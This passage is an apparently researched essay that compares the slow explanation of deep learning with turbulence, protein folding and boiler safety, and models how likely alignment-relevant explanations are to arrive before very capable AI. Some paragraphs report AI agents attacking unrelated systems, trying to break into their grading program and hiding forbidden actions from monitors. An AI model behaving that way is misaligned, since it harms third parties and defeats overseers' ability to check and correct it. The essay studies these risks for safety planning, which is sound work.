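Deep learning most closely resembles turbulence and protein folding, because its rules are known and its behavior can be fully recorded. Both are discouraging precedents. Superconductivity is a weaker match, because much of the delay in explaining it came from researchers lacking the necessary theoretical framework and measurements.

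The two main approaches to explaining deep learning also resemble different cases. Learning mechanics deals with averages over many parameters, as the theory of turbulence deals with averages over many eddies. Mechanistic interpretability studies how one particular network works, which is more like studying how one protein folds. Evolution shaped each protein's sequence, and training on human text and images shapes each network's parameters. In both cases, a general principle may therefore leave most of the details unexplained, as the funnel picture does for folding.

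Some optimism is reasonable because some of the main ideas may already exist, as they did for pulsars and turbo codes. Deep learning theorists have borrowed ideas from statistics and the physics of large systems to explain double descent in linear models and the curvature limit at the edge of stability. These ideas have been less useful when the answer depends on the structure of real data.

### Whether models change too fast to explain

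Turbulence and proteins stay the same while scientists study them, but engineers keep changing neural networks. An explanation of neural networks that takes 20 years to find may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

This has already happened to some extent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, partly because common training practices suppress it. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found that a small design change, replacing one standard formula for a unit's output with another, increased Adam's advantage. Even the random-label puzzle concerns networks that fit every training example perfectly, which large language models typically do not do, since they are trained on most of their text only once.

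The steam engine is the best reply to this objection. Between Newcomen's engine and Carnot's theory, James Watt added a separate condenser and other engineers introduced high-pressure steam. Carnot's limit on efficiency applied to all these engines and to later ones, because it depended only on the temperatures of the heat source and the heat sink. Some regularities in deep learning may be equally general. Liu and Gore fitted scaling laws of the same form to three separately developed families of language models, and researchers have found the edge of stability in several kinds of network.

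Theorists can therefore reduce the problem by choosing questions whose answers do not depend on one design, though they also have to keep up with practice, as the simplex method showed. Explanations of individual networks are more likely to go out of date. They would last longer if different networks learned similar mechanisms. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks improve, but also recent work showing that this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

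## What the lags imply for alignment timelines

Someone pessimistic about alignment could argue from these lags that very capable AI will probably arrive before anyone can explain it. They would say that researchers need to explain how neural networks learn in order to develop such AI safely, but that explanations of hard anomalies have often taken decades and very capable AI may arrive within a few years.

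The least obvious step in this argument is the claim that safety needs explanations. Developers can train and test a model in only a limited range of situations, and people then use it in others. The random-label experiment showed that a network's perfect score on its training examples does not reveal how it will do on new ones. For now, developers have to extrapolate from tests. If researchers could explain generalization, developers might be able to predict whether a model that behaves well in tests will still behave well when it is more capable, or when it has opportunities that nobody tested.

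### When very capable AI might arrive

Current forecasts run from 2027 to about 2040. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the early end. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

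The most important evidence Lifland and colleagues use comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They then tried several other methods, most of which extrapolate a recent trend, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they look, because some rely on figures for Anthropic alone. The earliest date also comes from the model whose forecast had just failed.

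In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep making large improvements to themselves with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil's forecast has shortened since an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, when he expected it to take about 30 more years before AI could do all remote work.

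Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, falls between the two. He expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

The recent record of AI forecasts somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Professional-standard forecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts less so, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. But 18 months is a short period for judging a forecast for 2040.

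### The chance of an explanation in time

If the yearly chance of an explanation is constant, the chance of getting one in time is

$$P = 1 - 2^{-st/H}$$

where *H* is the half-life, *t* is the number of years available, and *s* is the factor by which AI speeds up the research. For *H* we can try 25 years, the median lag of the hand-picked cases, and 46 years, the median without the three fastest. For *t* we can use three years, which roughly matches Patel's forecast, and 14, which matches Erdil's. With *H* = 25, *t* = 3 and no speed-up, the exponent is −3/25, or −0.12. Since 2<sup>−0.12</sup> is 0.92, the chance is about 8%.

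Developers may need several explanations, for example of how networks generalize, what goals training gives them and how their abilities grow with size. If developers need three, and the chance of having each one is *P* independently of the others, the chance of having all three is *P*³.

| Years available | Speed-up | One explanation, *H* = 25 | One explanation, *H* = 46 | Three explanations, *H* = 25 | Three explanations, *H* = 46 |
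|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 8% | 4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 14 | None | 32% | 19% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | Tenfold | 56% | 36% | 18% | 5% |
| 14 | Tenfold | 98% | 88% | 94% | 68% |

If a single theory supplied all three, the chance would be the same as for one.

The calculation assumes that the chance of an explanation is the same every year, which we can check roughly against the cases. Nine of the twelve were still open after ten years, about the age of the random-label puzzle if we count from 2016. Scientists explained none of the nine within the next three years and two (22%) within the next 14. This is close to the 4% and 19% that the formula gives with a half-life of 46 years, though nine cases are too few for a precise test.

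It also assumes that the historical cases fairly represent the anomalies that deep learning resembles. They may not, but the conclusion for short timelines does not depend much on this. Even with a half-life of ten years, the chance of an explanation within three years would be only 19%. Over Erdil's 14-year timeline, the chance would be 62%, so the choice of cases matters far more if AI arrives late.

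### Whether partial knowledge is enough

Developers may not need a full explanation. Engineers learned to build fairly safe steam boilers from measurements and simple rules that mostly weren't derived from thermodynamics.

Boilers became much more dangerous around 1800, when Richard Trevithick and others introduced high-pressure steam. One of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich in 1803 and killed several people. He then began fitting a lead plug that melted if the water ran low, which released the steam before the metal overheated. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated explosions with US government funding. Its experiments showed that a gradual rise in steam pressure was enough to burst a boiler violently. A popular theory had blamed explosive hydrogen, which hot iron was thought to produce from the water.

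The most useful rule is a short piece of mechanics. Imagine cutting a cylindrical boiler of radius *r* in half lengthwise. For each metre of length, steam at pressure *p* pushes the halves apart with a force of 2*rp*. The metal holds them together along two cuts, each as wide as the wall's thickness *w*, so the stress in the wall is

$$\sigma = \frac{2rp}{2w} = \frac{pr}{w}$$

For a boiler 1.2 metres across with walls 10 millimetres thick and a pressure of 0.7 megapascals, about seven times atmospheric pressure, the stress in the walls is 42 megapascals. Wrought iron breaks at roughly 300 megapascals, so the boiler has a safety factor of about seven. An engineer can work this out from the measured strength of the iron without knowing why metals give way at such low stresses, which physicists could not explain until 1934.

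Deep learning already has some partial knowledge of this kind. Simon and colleagues call such results "local theories", including scaling laws, rules for adjusting training settings, better optimizers and methods for tracing a model's output to the training data behind it. Most of these local theories help companies build more capable models more cheaply, which could shorten the time available, though tracing outputs to training data has a clearer use in safety. AlphaFold shows that a tool can be reliable enough to use before anyone can explain what it predicts.

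Boiler safety rules also took decades, which makes the history of boilers less encouraging than it first seems. Congress did not require pressure tests and licensed engineers on passenger steamboats until 1852, about 50 years after high-pressure steam came into use. Accidents became less frequent, but in 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. American engineers published a national boiler code only in 1914, after an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58.

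Engineers could learn from boiler explosions because even the worst destroyed only one boat or building. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Developers may therefore have much less time than boiler engineers did to write safety rules based on small accidents.

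Boiler inspectors also knew what to measure: pressure, thickness, water level and the strength of the metal. Nobody has a comparable list for AI systems, and Simon and colleagues argue that a theory would help regulators partly by identifying the relevant variables. AI models can also make inspection harder by trying to cover up disallowed actions. Partial knowledge can probably prevent many failures, but the boiler precedent does not show that it would be enough for a system whose important failures nobody has yet seen.

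### How much AI could help

AI systems could shorten the wait, as their recent work in mathematics suggests. In the table, a tenfold speed-up raises the chance of one explanation within three years from 8% to 56%. Some plans for alignment depend on such help, in the hope that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

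But the speed-up may come late. If it is negligible for the first two of the three years and tenfold only in the last, the researchers get the equivalent of 12 years' work instead of 30, and the chance falls from 56% to 28% (17% with a half-life of 46 years). With a constant speed-up of 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues give for current AI progress, the chance would be only 13%.

The same AI systems would also speed up the development of more capable AI. Suppose this development would take 14 years at the old pace, and AI makes both it and the search for explanations ten times faster. Researchers would then do 14 years' worth of work on explanations in 1.4 years, so the chance of finding one would still be 32%. If AI made the search only three times faster while still speeding up capabilities tenfold, the chance would drop to 11%. AI therefore raises the chance of an explanation only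 if it speeds up the search more than it speeds up capabilities. It may well speed up the search less, since an explanation takes longer to check than a test score.

Researchers who use an AI system to explain how AI systems work also have to check its explanation without assuming that the system is already aligned. Simon and colleagues argue that people will need a theory they can understand themselves, unless they are willing to let AI systems police one another.

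### How much time a slowdown would add

Amodei argues that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent them on alignment. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Today's models do enough of both to be worth studying.

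If the half-life is 25 years and AI doesn't help, two more years raise the chance of one explanation only from 8% to 13%. If AI makes the work ten times faster, they raise it from 56% to 75%. A slowdown is therefore most valuable if it limits capabilities work but lets AI systems keep working on explanations.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes something close to this. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) supports the idea but estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about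 two weeks and the second by about four. Five extra months would raise the 8% chance to about 9%.

Lifland thinks a safe slowdown would have to last many years. That is longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement, and Lifland wants companies to pause while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing is both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Amodei also believes it is possible to build AI safely, but Lifland does not expect anyone to know how to do so with high confidence within a year or two. The historical lags support Lifland's view of how long full explanations would take, but they are weak evidence about whether better training and testing would be enough, as Amodei hopes, and no evidence about whether China would agree to slow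 down.

### How researchers are changing their plans

Some researchers have already stopped waiting for full explanations. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into parts people can interpret. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

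Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so the team spends more time investigating what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write. The team therefore wants monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. Fully explaining the mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses translation tools of this kind in monitors, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

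Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change by December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems that bear directly on whether AI turns out well, with experiments to measure progress. These decisions make sense if timelines are short, but they could also delay full explanations, since two of the best-equipped teams now put less effort into finding them. Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalize.

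Simon and colleagues defend long-term theory against the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They argue that theory is already useful and will become more so as it develops. They doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expect the main advances to come from scientists working with AI. They also think learning mechanics could give interpretability a firmer basis, for instance by showing when researchers can safely assume that a network represents each concept separately.

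This year's proofs weaken their expectation that AI will need expert partners, because some took only a few days with little human direction. They also hope to answer their ten open questions within a decade, which would be soon enough if Erdil's median forecast is right but years too late if the AI Futures Project's is.

If a funder does not know which forecast is right, long-term theory can still be worth funding. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in 14, and anomalies have a half-life of 25 years with no speed-up. The overall chance of an explanation in time is then about 20%, and four-fifths of that comes from the 14-year case. A funder who thinks AI is unlikely to take that long should prefer work like that of Anthropic's team, unless AI systems could use the early theory to complete the explanation much faster.
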